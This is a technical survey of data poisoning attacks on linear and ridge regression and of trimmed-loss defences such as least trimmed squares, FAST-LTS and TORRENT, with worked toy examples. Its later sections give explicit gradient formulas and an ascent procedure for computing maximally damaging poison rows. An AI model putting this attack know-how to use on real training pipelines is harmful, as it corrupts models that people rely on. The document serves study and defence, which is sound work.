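# Optimized data poisoning of linear regression and trimmed-loss defences

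## Least squares, poisoned training data and two kinds of adversary

Linear regression predicts a number, such as a house price or a patient's dose of a drug, as a weighted sum of other numbers. The weights are learned from past cases, called the training data. In data poisoning, an attacker deliberately adds false cases to the training data so that the resulting model predicts badly. For linear models, the attacker can compute which false cases do the most harm. The main family of defences refits the model while discarding the cases that fit worst. A separate body of theory proves that some estimators remain accurate under heavy corruption, but much of it assumes an adversary who chose the corruption without seeing the data. How far these guarantees apply depends on how much more harm computed poison does than random error, and on exactly what each side assumes about the adversary.

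### The linear fit and its errors

A training set has n rows. Each row holds a vector of features x, the known quantities, and a response y, the number to predict. A linear model predicts f(x) = w·x + b, with one weight for each feature and an intercept b. The residual of a row is the difference between its response and the model's prediction. Ordinary least squares (OLS) picks the weights and intercept that minimize the mean squared error on the training data:

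MSE = (1/n) Σ (f(xᵢ) − yᵢ)²

Squaring the residuals makes least squares fragile. One row with a residual of 1 adds as much to the sum of squares as a hundred rows with residuals of 0.1, so minimizing the sum reduces accuracy on many ordinary rows to bring the fit slightly closer to one bad row.

Ridge regression adds a penalty on large weights. *Manipulating Machine Learning* (Jagielski, Oprea and colleagues, 2018), the first systematic study of poisoning in linear regression, writes the penalty as (λ/2)‖w‖², where λ sets its strength. *Generating Poisoning Attacks against Ridge Regression Models with Categorical Features* (Guedes-Ayala, Schewe and colleagues, 2025) omits the half, so its penalty is twice as large for the same λ. The penalty stabilizes the fit when features are correlated. It also makes the training problem strictly convex, so exactly one set of weights solves it, and an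 attacker who knows the data can compute those weights.

Low error on the training rows is weak evidence that a model is accurate, since some of those rows may be poisoned. Researchers therefore measure harm by the test MSE (the mean squared error on clean rows not used in training) and compare the poisoned model with one trained only on clean data.

### What one added point does

A very small data set shows the mechanism. Take n clean points with x spread evenly on [0,1] (say xᵢ = (i − ½)/n) and y = x, and fit a slope without an intercept. Setting the derivative of the squared error to zero gives

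w = Σxy / Σx²

On the clean data, the fitted slope w is 1 and every residual is zero. The sum Σx² is n/3, up to a negligible correction of 1/(12n). A fitted slope of w gives a test MSE of (1 − w)²/3 on fresh points from the same line.

Now add one point (x_p, y_p). The new slope is (n/3 + x_p·y_p) / (n/3 + x_p²), and so the change is

w′ − 1 = x_p (y_p − x_p) / (n/3 + x_p²)

The numerator multiplies the point's residual from the clean line, in brackets, by the point's position. A large residual alone is therefore not enough, as a few cases with n = 100 show.

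| Added point | Residual from the clean line | Leverage | New slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 1) | 1 | 0 | 1.000 |
| (0.5, 1) | 0.5 | 0.007 | 1.007 |
| (0.5, 0) | −0.5 | 0.007 | 0.993 |
| (1, 1) | 0 | 0.029 | 1.000 |
| (1, 0) | −1 | 0.029 | 0.971 |

Leverage measures how strongly a point can pull the fit because of its feature values, regardless of its response. Here it equals x_p² / (n/3 + x_p²), the amount by which the fitted value at x_p moves when y_p moves by one. The line turns about the origin, so changing the response at x = 1 turns it more than the same change at x = 0.5, and a change at x = 0 has no effect. (With an intercept, the pivot moves to the mean of x, and both ends of the range gain leverage.) A point with high leverage does not necessarily do harm. The point (1, 1) has as much leverage as any point in the square but leaves the slope unchanged.

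With several features, the same algebra shows that the new point changes the weights by (XᵀX)⁻¹x_p·r / (1 + x_pᵀ(XᵀX)⁻¹x_p), where X is the matrix of clean features and r is the new point's residual from the clean fit. The attacker still wants both a large residual and a position far out in the feature space. Jagielski and colleagues observed the same pattern on real data, where the most effective points lay near the corners of the allowed range.

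The most damaging single point in the unit square is (1, 0), which lowers the slope. The largest increase in slope, from a point near (0.5, 1), is only a quarter as big. A point drawn uniformly at random from the square lowers the slope by 0.0025 on average, about a twelfth as much as (1, 0) does, and the test MSE scales with the square of the slope error. Even in this simple problem, with one added row and no sophisticated algorithm, chosen corruption does much more damage than random corruption.

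Ridge regression reduces the poisoning point's effect on the slope but does not eliminate it. With λ = 0.1 in the form that includes the factor of one half, adding the point (1, 0) lowers the slope from 0.870 to 0.846, a shift of 0.023 compared with 0.029 for OLS. The penalty is still a poor defence here, because shrinking the clean slope from 1 to 0.870 raises the test MSE about twenty times as much as the poisoning point did under OLS.

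### What the attacker may do

A threat model specifies what the attacker can change, what the attacker knows, and what counts as success. Most work on regression starts from Jagielski and colleagues' threat model, in which the attacker adds p rows to n clean ones but doesn't change the clean ones. The attacker chooses the features and response of each added row, within the range of the clean data, which is usually [0,1] for every variable after scaling.

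That range greatly limits the attacker. Without it, a single point at x = 1 with y = −1000 would change the slope from 1 to about −28 in the example above with n = 100. Deng, Garg and colleagues (2020) bound the added rows for this reason in *A Separation Result Between Data-oblivious and Data-aware Poisoning Attacks*, and note that the learner could enforce the bound by clipping extreme values. Every comparison of attacks within [0,1] therefore assumes that the defender already enforces that range.

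Some threat models give the attacker less freedom. Guedes-Ayala and colleagues let the attacker choose the numerical features in [0,1] and the categories, but hold the responses fixed. A categorical feature, such as a neighbourhood, becomes a group of 0/1 columns, and each added row must have exactly one 1 in each group, or it would be visibly false. *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings* (Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes attackers who control only the responses, only the features, or both. *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) uses the same division for neural networks. In the toy data, an attacker who must use x = 0.5 can move the slope by 0.007, and so can one who must use y = 1. An attacker who can choose both x and y can move it by 0.029.

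A white-box attacker knows the training data, the learning algorithm and the trained weights. A black-box attacker knows the features and the algorithm but must use a substitute data set. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues assume the attacker knows the data and the model but not the defence. This restricts the attacker, because the rows that most harm plain OLS may not be the ones that most harm a learner that discards rows with large residuals before fitting.

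An attacker may want to cause general error, which the security literature calls an availability or indiscriminate attack, or error on chosen cases, called an integrity or targeted attack. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues also distinguish attackers who want error of any kind from those who want a particular kind, such as predictions that are always too high. The regression literature deals mostly with general error of any kind. Formally, the attacker maximizes the error on clean data of a model trained on the poisoned set. This is called bilevel optimization because training the model is itself an optimization problem inside the attacker's.

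Papers measure the amount of poison in two ways, and confusing them makes an attack look stronger or weaker than it is. The poisoning ratio, α = p/n, is the number of poisoning points p divided by the number of clean points n. The poisoning rate is the share of the whole training set that is poisoned, p/(n + p) = α/(1 + α). Adding 25 poisoning points to 100 clean ones gives a ratio of 0.25 but a rate of 20%. The difference is small at low levels (a 4% rate is α ≈ 0.042) but grows with α, and at α = 1 the rate is only 50%.

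Jagielski and colleagues tested poisoning rates from 4% to 20% because, they argued, an attacker can reasonably control only a small fraction of the participants in a crowdsourcing scheme or of the packets in a network. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues dispute this for sensor data, arguing that sensors come from a few suppliers, so many share the same weakness and an attacker who can compromise one can compromise many with negligible extra effort. They infer that an attacker will often prefer many slightly false rows to a few wildly false ones. Their argument is based on how people buy equipment rather than on a count of real attacks. It is plausible for factories but less so for, say, hospital records.

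### Oblivious and adaptive adversaries

An oblivious adversary chooses the corruption before seeing the sampled data. An adaptive adversary chooses it after seeing the data, and usually knows the learning algorithm too. In *On the power of adaptivity in statistical adversaries*, Blanc, Lange and colleagues (2021) describe the oblivious adversary as altering the distribution from which the learner's sample is drawn, and the adaptive adversary as altering a sample already drawn from the clean distribution. When the corruption consists of added rows, statisticians call the oblivious case Huber contamination, and the adaptive case is data poisoning. An adaptive adversary with budget η may add nη/(1 − η) rows to n clean ones, so η is the poisoning rate and η/(1 − η) is α.

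As Deng and colleagues define it, an oblivious attacker knows the learning algorithm and the full distribution of the data. It differs from the other kind of adversary only in that it must choose the poison before the sample is drawn rather than after. On the toy data, this restriction does not weaken the attack, because anyone who knows that clean points follow y = x on [0,1] will pick (1, 0) without seeing the sample.

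Seeing the training data helps an attacker when the weakness arises by chance in that particular sample. Deng and colleagues showed this with LASSO, a relative of ridge regression whose penalty sets many weights to exactly zero and so selects features. With enough irrelevant features, one will by chance come close to being selected, and a few added rows will get it selected. An attacker who sees the data can look for that feature, while an oblivious one must guess. They proved that for any budget of added rows, and any two success probabilities ε₁ < ε₂, there is a regression problem with Gaussian data on which no oblivious attacker succeeds with probability above ε₁ and some data-aware attacker succeeds with probability at least ε₂. In their simulation, with 300 rows and 500,000 features, the oblivious attacker needed significantly more added rows on average. On two noisy gene-expression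 data sets, even half of the data was not enough to find the weakest feature.

Blanc and colleagues showed that a learner can remove this separation when the adversary only adds rows. The learner collects a larger sample, lets the adversary corrupt it, and trains on a random subset, which cancels the advantage the adversary gains from seeing the data. The extra data needed is polynomial in the original sample size and in the logarithm of the number of possible data points, and they remark that this procedure would protect the LASSO learner. *Adaptive and oblivious statistical adversaries are equivalent* (2024) extends the result to other kinds of corruption, such as deletion of rows. But subsampling protects a method against adaptive adversaries only if the method is already robust to oblivious ones. It does not protect OLS, which fails against an oblivious adversary who adds copies of (1,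 0).

The second difference, which matters more for regression than the first, is that a poisoning attacker adds rows and chooses both their features and their responses, while work on regression with oblivious noise usually lets the adversary corrupt only the responses. Suggala, Bhatia and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Hard Thresholding for Near-optimal Consistent Robust Regression*, assume y = x·w* + ε + b*, where w* is the true weight vector, ε is ordinary noise and b* is the corruption. The entries of b* can be arbitrarily large, but b* must be independent of the features and the noise. d'Orsi, Novikov and Steurer (2020), in *Consistent regression when oblivious outliers overwhelm*, also leave the features clean and fix the noise vector before drawing them.

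The word "oblivious" covers two different assumptions. The oblivious adversary of Blanc and colleagues cannot see the sample but can still place every false row at x = 1 with y = 0. The oblivious adversary of Suggala and colleagues cannot do this, because the errors may not depend on x. This second assumption makes it possible to recover w* when nearly all the responses are corrupt. Against adaptive outliers, as d'Orsi and colleagues point out, the error can vanish only if the share of outliers vanishes too. The equivalence theorems do not cover this difference, since they compare adversaries who make the same type of corruption.

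Some adversaries fall between these two kinds. *The Full Landscape of Robust Mean Testing* (2023) lets oblivious corruptions depend on one another but not on the clean sample, and treats Huber contamination, where each false point is drawn independently, as weaker still. For corrupted responses, *Corruption-tolerant Algorithms for Generalized Linear Models* (2022) ranks adversaries by what they control. The weakest puts random values in random rows. A partially adaptive adversary sees everything before choosing the false values but cannot choose the rows, and a fully adaptive one chooses both. On the toy data with n = 100, overwriting the response in a random row with 0 lowers the slope by 0.010 on average. Doing so in the row with the largest x lowers it by 0.030, about as much as adding the point (1, 0).

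## Regression that discards large residuals, 1984 to 2015

Statisticians studied regression with false rows long before the practice was called poisoning. Their usual measure of robustness is the breakdown point, the smallest share of corrupted data that can move an estimate arbitrarily far. *Least Median of Squares Regression* (Rousseeuw, 1984) used a version for finite samples, the smallest m/N for which replacing m of the N rows with arbitrary values can move the estimate without limit. For OLS this is 1/N, since one row is enough, and it tends to 0% as N grows.

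The older remedies replaced the squared residual with a loss that grows more slowly. L1 regression minimizes the sum of absolute residuals, and Huber's loss is quadratic for small residuals and linear for large ones. Both limit the effect of an extreme response, but neither limits the effect of an extreme feature value, so their breakdown point is also 0%. In the toy data, the n = 100 clean points lie on y = x and their x values sum to 50, so moving the slope away from 1 by a small amount δ adds 50δ to their sum of absolute residuals. Adding a single false row at (51, 0) drops the L1 slope from 1 to 0, because moving the slope towards 0 by δ reduces that row's absolute residual by 51δ. A row at (51, 51M) would move the slope to M, for any M.

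This failure requires a feature value far outside the clean range. If the attacker must stay in the unit square, each false row has a weight of at most 1, and at least 50 are needed to move the L1 slope at all. This limit gives less protection when there are many features, because a corner of the allowed range can be far from every clean row.

A third family, the generalized M-estimators, gives less weight to rows with extreme features. Their breakdown point is at most 1/(d + 1), where d is the number of coefficients. This limit is 33% for a line with an intercept and 9% for a model with ten coefficients.

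### Least trimmed squares

Rousseeuw kept the square and changed the sum. His least median of squares (LMS) estimator minimizes the median squared residual, which for a line means finding the narrowest strip that covers half the points. The same paper proposed least trimmed squares (LTS), which minimizes the sum of the h smallest squared residuals:

minimize over w: r²₍₁₎(w) + r²₍₂₎(w) + … + r²₍ₕ₎(w)

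Here r²₍₁₎ ≤ r²₍₂₎ ≤ … are the squared residuals of all N rows in increasing order, so each candidate w has its own set of h best-fitting rows. With h just over N/2, the breakdown point is close to 50%. No estimator can do better in general, because once half the rows are false they can form a pattern as consistent as the true one. Rousseeuw proved the breakdown point for LMS and stated it for LTS, which he preferred on statistical grounds. The error of LTS shrinks like N^(−1/2), the same rate as for OLS, while the error of LMS shrinks more slowly, like N^(−1/3).

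High leverage does not help the attacker here. As long as slightly less than half the rows are false, there are h clean rows, and the best fit to them has a finite loss. Any other fit must also keep h rows, at least d of them clean. Unless the clean rows are degenerate, a fit that is wrong enough cannot pass near d of them at once, so its loss exceeds that of the clean fit. This holds whether a false row is at x = 51 or x = 51,000.

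On the toy data, if the learner keeps h = 100 rows, the true slope has a trimmed loss of zero. Another slope can reach zero only if 100 false rows lie on its line, so an attack with fewer rows cannot move the exact optimum away from the true slope. This depends on the clean points lying exactly on the line. With ordinary noise, a false row can replace a clean one if its residual is smaller than the noise.

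Rousseeuw tested LMS on 30 good points and a cluster of 20 bad points centred on (7, 2). The good points followed y = x + 2, with x between 1 and 4 and noise of standard deviation 0.2. He chose 40% contamination because generalized M-estimators can tolerate at most one-third. OLS gave a slope of −0.47 and an intercept of 5.62, and Huber's estimator and two generalized M-estimators gave almost the same line. LMS gave a slope of 0.97 and an intercept of 2.09, and it still fitted the good points when there were 26 of them and 24 bad ones.

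The OLS fit had tilted so far towards the bad cluster that its largest residuals belonged to good points. A learner who fitted OLS once and deleted the worst-fitting rows would therefore have deleted good data. The same masking appeared in a real data set of 20 wood samples in which Rousseeuw had replaced four rows with outliers. Only one row stood out in the OLS residuals, and it was not an outlier, while the LMS residuals clearly showed all four outliers.

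A high breakdown point, however, rules out only unlimited error, so the error can still be large. Rousseeuw himself called it closer to a necessary condition than a sufficient one. Under the threat model that confines every variable to [0,1], it doesn't even separate good estimators from bad. On the toy data, an attacker confined to the unit square can never push the OLS slope outside the range from 0 to 1 + 3α, so OLS does not break down either. The breakdown point does not measure how large the error gets, which is what matters under this threat model.

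### Why the optimum is hard to compute

The trimmed loss is not convex, because the set of kept rows changes as w changes. Bertsimas, Copenhaver and Mazumder (2017), in *The Trimmed Lasso*, write LTS as a joint minimization over the coefficients and the choice of h rows. They call it optimistic because the learner picks the rows that give the lowest loss. There are about 2 × 10⁴⁰ ways to choose 100 rows out of 150.

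The best h rows always lie inside a band centred on the fitted plane, which rules out most of these choices. Mount, Netanyahu and colleagues (2012) used this in *On the Least Trimmed Squares Estimator* to cut the number of candidate sets to order N^(d+1). Their exact algorithm takes time of order N² for a line with an intercept and N^(d+1) for three or more coefficients. With 150 rows and ten coefficients, it still needs about 10²⁴ operations.

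They also gave evidence that no method can be much faster. If deciding whether any d + 1 of N points lie on a common plane is as hard as it appears, then a learner that trims a fixed share of the rows needs time of order N^(d−1) even to find a fit whose trimmed loss is within a constant factor of the optimum. The estimator with the strong guarantee therefore takes too long to compute for most real data sets, and practical software computes something else.

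### The refit-and-trim step

The practical substitute starts from any fit, then repeatedly selects the h rows with the smallest squared residuals and fits least squares to those rows alone. Rousseeuw and Van Driessen called each round a concentration step, or C-step, and built their FAST-LTS algorithm (2006) on it.

The trimmed loss can never rise. Write L(w, S) for the sum of squared residuals of the rows in S under coefficients w. Let S_t be the h best-fitting rows under w_t, and let w_{t+1} be the least squares fit to S_t. Then

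L(w_{t+1}, S_{t+1}) ≤ L(w_{t+1}, S_t) ≤ L(w_t, S_t)

The right-hand inequality holds because w_{t+1} minimizes the loss on S_t. The left-hand one holds because S_{t+1} contains the h rows with the smallest losses under w_{t+1}. Both inequalities still hold when a ridge penalty is added to L, and TRIM, the 2018 defence against poisoning, relies on this.

The procedure also stops after finitely many steps. Each set of h rows has one minimum loss, so no set can recur while the loss is strictly decreasing. There are finitely many such sets, so the loss must eventually stay the same, at which point the learner stops.

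At that point, neither refitting the coefficients w nor reselecting the rows can lower the loss. If the last kept row has a smaller absolute residual than the first discarded one, a small change in w leaves the kept set unchanged and cannot lower the loss, so the fit is a local minimum. But a very different w, paired with a very different set of rows, may have a far smaller loss, and the procedure never compares the two fits.

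The table uses the earlier toy data with copies of (1, 0) added. The fit starts from OLS on all rows and keeps 100 rows at each step. The loss is the sum of the 100 smallest squared residuals.

| Fit | Slope, 40 copies | Loss, 40 copies | Slope, 50 copies | Loss, 50 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLS on all rows | 0.455 | 9.18 | 0.400 | 8.89 |
| After one refit | 0.529 | 7.41 | 0.233 | 5.17 |
| After two refits | 1.000 | 0 | 0.077 | 3.85 |
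| After three refits | 1.000 | 0 | 0.077 | 3.85 |

With 40 copies, the first trim removes 23 false rows and 17 clean ones. This raises the slope, and the second trim removes every false row. With 50 copies, the first trim removes 17 false rows and 33 clean ones, all from the right-hand end of the line, where the clean rows have the most leverage. The slope falls, the clean rows at that end fit even worse, and the next trim removes 50 clean rows and no false ones. The loss falls at every step, as proved, but the fit moves towards the wrong line.

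The procedure recovers from 41 copies, but 42 are enough to trap it. The trapped fit is worse than using no defence. With 50 copies, a poisoning rate of 33%, its test MSE is 0.284, compared with 0.120 for plain OLS. The trapped procedure misses the exact LTS optimum, which still has slope 1 and zero loss.

### Many starts from tiny subsets

FAST-LTS deals with bad local minima by starting from many random subsets of the data. SAS's *The ROBUSTREG Procedure*, the manual for one commercial implementation, describes the steps. The program draws a random subset with as many rows as there are coefficients, fits those rows exactly, keeps the h rows with the smallest residuals, and takes two C-steps. It repeats this 500 times by default, then runs the ten fits with the lowest trimmed loss to convergence and reports the best of them. For large data sets, it runs the early stages on random subgroups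 of about 300 rows and only the last stage on all rows. The open-source Python library robpy uses the same defaults of 500 starts, two C-steps and ten retained fits.

The subsets are tiny because a small sample is more likely to be entirely clean. With one coefficient, as in the toy data, each start uses a single row. A clean row gives a slope of exactly 1, and with 50 false rows out of 150, the chance of drawing a clean one is two thirds. The chance that ten starts all draw false rows is 1 in 59,049, so FAST-LTS is very unlikely to get stuck the way a single start from OLS does.

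The advantage shrinks as the number of coefficients grows. Mount, Netanyahu and colleagues (2016), in *A practical approximation algorithm for the LTS estimator*, estimated the chance of an all-clean start as roughly (h/N)^d. If a third of the rows are false, the chance that at least one of 500 starts is clean is over 99.9% for ten coefficients, about 14% for twenty and 0.3% for thirty. These figures are somewhat pessimistic, since C-steps can also reach a good fit from a start that contains a false row.

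A clean start can also fail if the few sampled rows lie close together, because small errors in their responses then produce large errors in the fit. Mount and colleagues proved that enough random starts will come within a constant factor of the optimal loss, provided the clean rows are well spread and none has extreme leverage. Their bound requires about 1.1 million starts for ten coefficients, with two thirds of the rows kept and 99% confidence. It ignores the C-steps, which they found much harder to analyse, so it is a poor guide to how many starts a user needs in practice. FAST-LTS has no guarantee on the quality of its answer.

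The learner must also choose h. Keeping barely half the rows gives the most protection but discards nearly half of a clean data set. SAS keeps about three quarters by default, which lowers the breakdown point to about 25%. Rousseeuw suggested using the robust fit to identify outliers and then running least squares on the remaining rows, which recovers most of the lost precision.

### TORRENT and exact recovery

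The refit-and-trim idea is older than LTS. *Robust Regression via Hard Thresholding* (Bhatia, Jain and Kar, 2015) traces it to Legendre, who in 1805 advised rejecting the equations with inadmissibly large errors and solving again with the rest. The paper studies when a single run, without random restarts, is guaranteed to recover the true coefficients.

In their model, the responses are y = x·w* + b, where w* is the true weight vector and b is nonzero on only a limited share of the rows. The adversary sees the features, the clean responses and w* before choosing which responses to corrupt and by how much. It can also choose w* after seeing the features. Earlier guarantees for L1 methods held when almost every response was corrupt, but only if the corruption was oblivious.

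TORRENT starts with all rows in the active set. In each round it updates the coefficients on the active set, computes every row's residual, and makes the (1 − β)N rows with the smallest residuals the new active set. The trimmed share β must be at least the corrupted share. The fully corrective version, TORRENT-FC, refits least squares in each round, which is the same as repeating the C-step from an OLS fit. TORRENT-GD takes one gradient step instead of refitting, which needs less computation. TORRENT-HYB takes gradient steps while the active set is changing a lot and refits once the set stabilizes.

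The guarantee rests on a condition on the feature matrix. For a set of rows S, the eigenvalues of the sum of xxᵀ over S measure how firmly those rows hold the fit in each direction. Let Λ_β be the largest such eigenvalue over all sets of βN rows, and λ_{1−β} the smallest over all sets of (1 − β)N rows. If

(1 + √2) · Λ_β / λ_{1−β} < 1

then TORRENT-FC converges to w* exactly, and the error shrinks by at least this factor at each round. In words, no small group of rows may have too much leverage compared with any large group. The condition must cover every possible group because the adversary can pick the worst one. (A linear rescaling of the features is allowed first, so correlation between features does no harm.)

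The proof has two steps. After a refit, the error in the coefficients depends only on the corruption still in the active set. After a trim, the active rows have no more total squared residual than an equally large set of clean rows would, so the coefficient error limits how large the remaining corruption can be. Together, these steps bound the remaining corruption at each round by (1 + √2)Λ_β/λ_{1−β} times its size in the previous round. If that factor is below 1, the corruption shrinks toward zero.

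On the toy data, the condition holds for up to ten corrupted responses out of 100, whatever values the adversary chooses. For Gaussian features and enough rows, Bhatia and colleagues state that the condition holds with high probability when β is below 1/65, or about 1.5%. Their written proof reaches only 1/190, but they say that tighter inequalities would give 1/65. Both figures are far below one half, the limit for any algorithm facing this adversary. An adversary who controls half the responses can pick a false vector w̃ and set those responses to x·w̃, which leaves two equally good answers.

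Exact recovery also requires that the clean responses have no noise. With ordinary noise of standard deviation σ, the guaranteed error is a constant times σ and does not shrink to zero as the amount of data grows. Later estimators for oblivious noise do achieve error that goes to zero.

In experiments, TORRENT tolerated much more corruption than the theorem guarantees. Bhatia and colleagues drew Gaussian features and a random w*, chose the rows to corrupt at random, and added uniformly distributed errors of up to five times the largest clean response in either direction. They compared TORRENT with the best L1 solver they could find, tuning its penalty by grid search. They counted a run as a success if the relative error in w* was below 10⁻⁴, and repeated each setting 100 times.

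TORRENT-FC and TORRENT-HYB succeeded at higher levels of corruption than the L1 solver. With white noise added, they had lower error than the solver at every level of corruption up to 50%. Raising the size of the corruptions from one to twenty times the largest clean response made TORRENT more accurate, because large ones are easy to spot, while the L1 solver got worse. TORRENT was also about 20 times faster with 50,000 features and 40% corruption, and about 50 times faster on features of very unequal scale. In a sparse problem, where most true weights were zero, a variant called TORRENT-HD recovered w* with 70% of the responses corrupt, while the L1 solver failed above 50%.

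These results show that TORRENT handles gross random errors very well. They do not test the theorem's main claim, which concerns an adversary who sees the data. The success at 70% corruption depends on the corruption being random, since an adaptive adversary can defeat any method at 50%. For errors chosen by an adversary, the paper's evidence is its proof, which limits the corruption to 1.5% or less.

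### The features must be clean

TORRENT's guarantee requires every feature value to be genuine, and the 1/65 figure assumes that all the features come from the Gaussian distribution. A poisoning attacker also chooses features, and can break the condition with a single row.

If one false row at (100, 0) is added to the 100 clean toy points, OLS fits a slope of 0.003 and the false row's residual is only 0.33, smaller than the residuals of 67 clean rows. A learner who trims any share up to half discards only clean rows, in this round and every later one, so the fit never recovers. The same row has no effect on the exact LTS optimum. Clipping the features to [0,1] prevents this attack, but the 42 copies of (1, 0) that trap the procedure lie within that range.

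Guarantees that allow false features were available by 2015, but they were much weaker. Bhatia and colleagues cite an algorithm by Chen, Caramanis and Mannor (2013) that tolerates arbitrary corruption in both features and responses, with an error that grows as the corrupted share times √d. The bound is useful only when the corrupted share is below about 1/√d, which is 10% for 100 features and 1% for 10,000. It does not guarantee exact recovery, even with unlimited data and very little corruption.

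## Computing the most damaging training points, 2012 to 2018

On the toy data, it is easy to see that (1, 0) is the worst row to add, but an attacker placing a hundred rows with 275 features each has to compute them. Between 2012 and 2018, security researchers worked out how to compute damaging rows, first for classifiers and then for regression.

### From classifiers to regression

In *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*, Biggio, Nelson and Laskov (2012) attacked the support vector machine (SVM), a classifier that separates two classes with the widest possible margin. Their attacker adds a point with a fixed false label and moves its features to raise the retrained classifier's error on a separate validation set. Retraining for every possible position would take too long, so they derived the gradient of the validation error with respect to the point's features from the optimality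 conditions that a trained SVM satisfies. When the added point moves slightly, the solution must shift so that these conditions still hold, and this determines the gradient. The attacker moves the point a small step in the direction that increases the error, retrains and repeats.

For an SVM, this calculation holds only while the same training points determine the boundary, so the steps must be small. With a linear boundary, the error can grow without limit as the poisoning point moves away from the data, so Biggio and colleagues confined it to a box. On two-dimensional test data, the ascent ended in a corner of the box.

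In *Is Feature Selection Secure against Training Data Poisoning?*, Xiao, Biggio and colleagues (2015) extended the approach to LASSO, ridge regression and the elastic net, which mixes the LASSO and ridge penalties. They used these models to detect malicious PDF files and to select the features that matter for the task. Poisoning less than 5% of the training set made LASSO's choice of features almost random. Deng and colleagues later based their separation between oblivious and data-aware attackers on the same weakness. Xiao and colleagues also pointed out that if an antivirus program labels the collected files, the attacker must build files that the program will label as the attack requires.

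Mei and Zhu (2015) reached the same kind of problem through machine teaching, the study of how a teacher can choose training examples that lead a learner to a given model. In this framing, a poisoning attacker is a teacher who wants the learner to reach a harmful model. *An Overview of Machine Teaching* (2018) defines the attack as a small change to the training set that makes the trained model meet some condition, such as giving a particular wrong answer on a particular case. The attacker looks for the smallest change that achieves a fixed goal, whereas in the regression literature the attacker maximizes the harm done with a fixed number of rows.

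*Optimization Problems for Machine Learning* (2019), a survey, lists linear regression among the learners for which the machine-teaching approach had already produced attacks, so Jagielski and colleagues' description of their 2018 work as the first to consider poisoning linear regression is too strong. Their main addition was an attacker who optimizes the response as well as the features. Earlier attacks on classifiers set the label at the start and kept it fixed because it has only a few possible values, whereas a regression response can take any value in the allowed range.

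### The attacker's problem and its gradient

Let D be the clean training rows and D_p the p poisoning rows. The attacker solves

maximize over D_p: W(θ*), where θ* minimizes L(D ∪ D_p, θ)

In the bilevel problem, θ stands for the weights and intercept together, L is the learner's training loss, including any penalty, and W is the error on unpoisoned rows.

The learner's problem is convex, but the attacker's has several peaks. Suppose the attacker adds 25 rows, all at the same position, to the 100 clean toy rows. Test error is highest when the added rows are at (1, 0), where they lower the slope to 0.571. There is a second peak near (0.43, 1), where they raise the slope to 1.161 but produce only a seventh as much test error. An attacker who climbs from a bad starting point can end up on the lower peak.

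To climb at all, the attacker needs to know how the fitted θ moves when one poisoning point moves. For ridge regression this has an exact answer. Let x̃ be a row's features followed by a 1, so that the model's prediction is x̃·θ, and let N = n + p. At the fitted θ the derivative of the training loss is zero. After multiplication by N/2, the condition reads

Σ x̃ᵢ(x̃ᵢ·θ − yᵢ) + (Nλ/2)Gθ = 0

The sum covers all N rows. G is the identity matrix with its last diagonal entry set to zero, since the penalty does not apply to the intercept. Setting λ = 0 gives OLS.

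Now let the attacker move one point (x_c, y_c). The learner refits, so the condition still holds, and its total derivative with respect to anything the attacker changes must be zero. Define

A = Σ x̃ᵢx̃ᵢᵀ + (Nλ/2)G and r = y_c − x̃_c·θ

so that r is the point's residual from the poisoned fit. Differentiating with respect to the response gives

A ∂θ/∂y_c − x̃_c = 0, so ∂θ/∂y_c = A⁻¹x̃_c

Feature j of the point appears twice in the condition, once in the vector x̃_c and once inside the prediction, so its derivative has two terms:

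A ∂θ/∂x_cj + w_j x̃_c − r e_j = 0, so ∂θ/∂x_cj = A⁻¹(r e_j − w_j x̃_c)

where e_j has a 1 in place j and zeros elsewhere. The ridge penalty enlarges A and so makes the fit respond less to any given movement of the point. For LASSO the penalty adds nothing to A, and the formula applies only to features with nonzero weights, for as long as that set of features stays the same.

With a single feature and no intercept, the derivatives of the slope w with respect to y_c and x_c are x_c/A and (y_c − 2wx_c)/A, respectively. For a point at (0.5, 0) added to the 100 clean toy rows, the derivative with respect to x_c is −0.030, so moving the point to x = 0.6 should lower the slope by about 0.003. Refitting confirms this.

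The last step is the chain rule. Let g be the derivative of W with respect to θ. If W is the mean squared error on m validation rows, then g = (2/m) Σ x̃ⱼ(x̃ⱼ·θ − yⱼ), summed over those rows. With v = A⁻¹g,

∂W/∂y_c = v·x̃_c

∂W/∂x_c = r·v_w − (v·x̃_c)·w

where v_w is v without its last entry. All poisoning points share the same v, so at any given fit the attacker needs only one linear solve to find the gradient for every point.

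The formulas are easiest to interpret for OLS when the poison is a small share of the data and W is the error on the clean training rows. Then v is approximately (2/n)(θ − θ₀), where θ₀ is the clean fit, and v·x̃_c is proportional to how far the poison has moved the prediction at x_c. The first formula moves y_c further in the direction in which the poison has moved that prediction.

Two terms move the features. The term −(v·x̃_c)w moves the point along the slope of the fitted surface so that the prediction there moves away from the point's response and the residual grows. The term r·v_w moves the point towards places where the poisoned and clean models disagree more. On the toy data, both terms increase x for a point below the line, and the point ends at (1, 0).

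Jagielski and colleagues give a similar interpretation, but their printed formulas contain slips. Their simplified gradient for the features uses the difference between the two models' predictions instead of the point's own residual. On the toy data, that version would move a point at (1, 0) inwards once the slope had fallen below 0.5, although moving it outwards always does more damage. Their general formula also has an extra factor of 2, which for OLS only rescales the step. It also has a wrongly transposed matrix, which changes the step's direction when there are several features.

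### The ascent loop

The attack starts from an initial set of p poisoning points and fits the model to the clean and poisoned rows together. Then, for each point in turn, it computes the gradient, searches along that direction for a step that increases W, clips any value outside [0,1] to the nearest boundary, and refits the model. If a step fails to make progress, the attack shrinks the step size by a quarter. It stops when a full pass through the points changes W by less than 10⁻⁵.

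Jagielski and colleagues varied three parts of this loop. They made the starting poison points by copying random clean rows and changing the responses. Inverse flipping (InvFlip) replaces y with 1 − y, and boundary flipping (BFlip) rounds 1 − y to 0 or 1. They tried many ways of choosing the starting features and found none that did much better than random selection. For the objective W, they used either the error on a separate validation set or the loss on the clean training rows, including the penalty. They let the loop move either the features alone or the features and the response together.

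The baseline, BGD, adapts the attack of Xiao and colleagues. It starts from InvFlip, moves only the features and maximizes the loss on the clean training rows. OptP is whichever combination of these choices did the most damage for a given model and data set. An attacker with validation data could make much the same selection, but the reported gains of OptP over BGD include the benefit of choosing the best attack after seeing the results.

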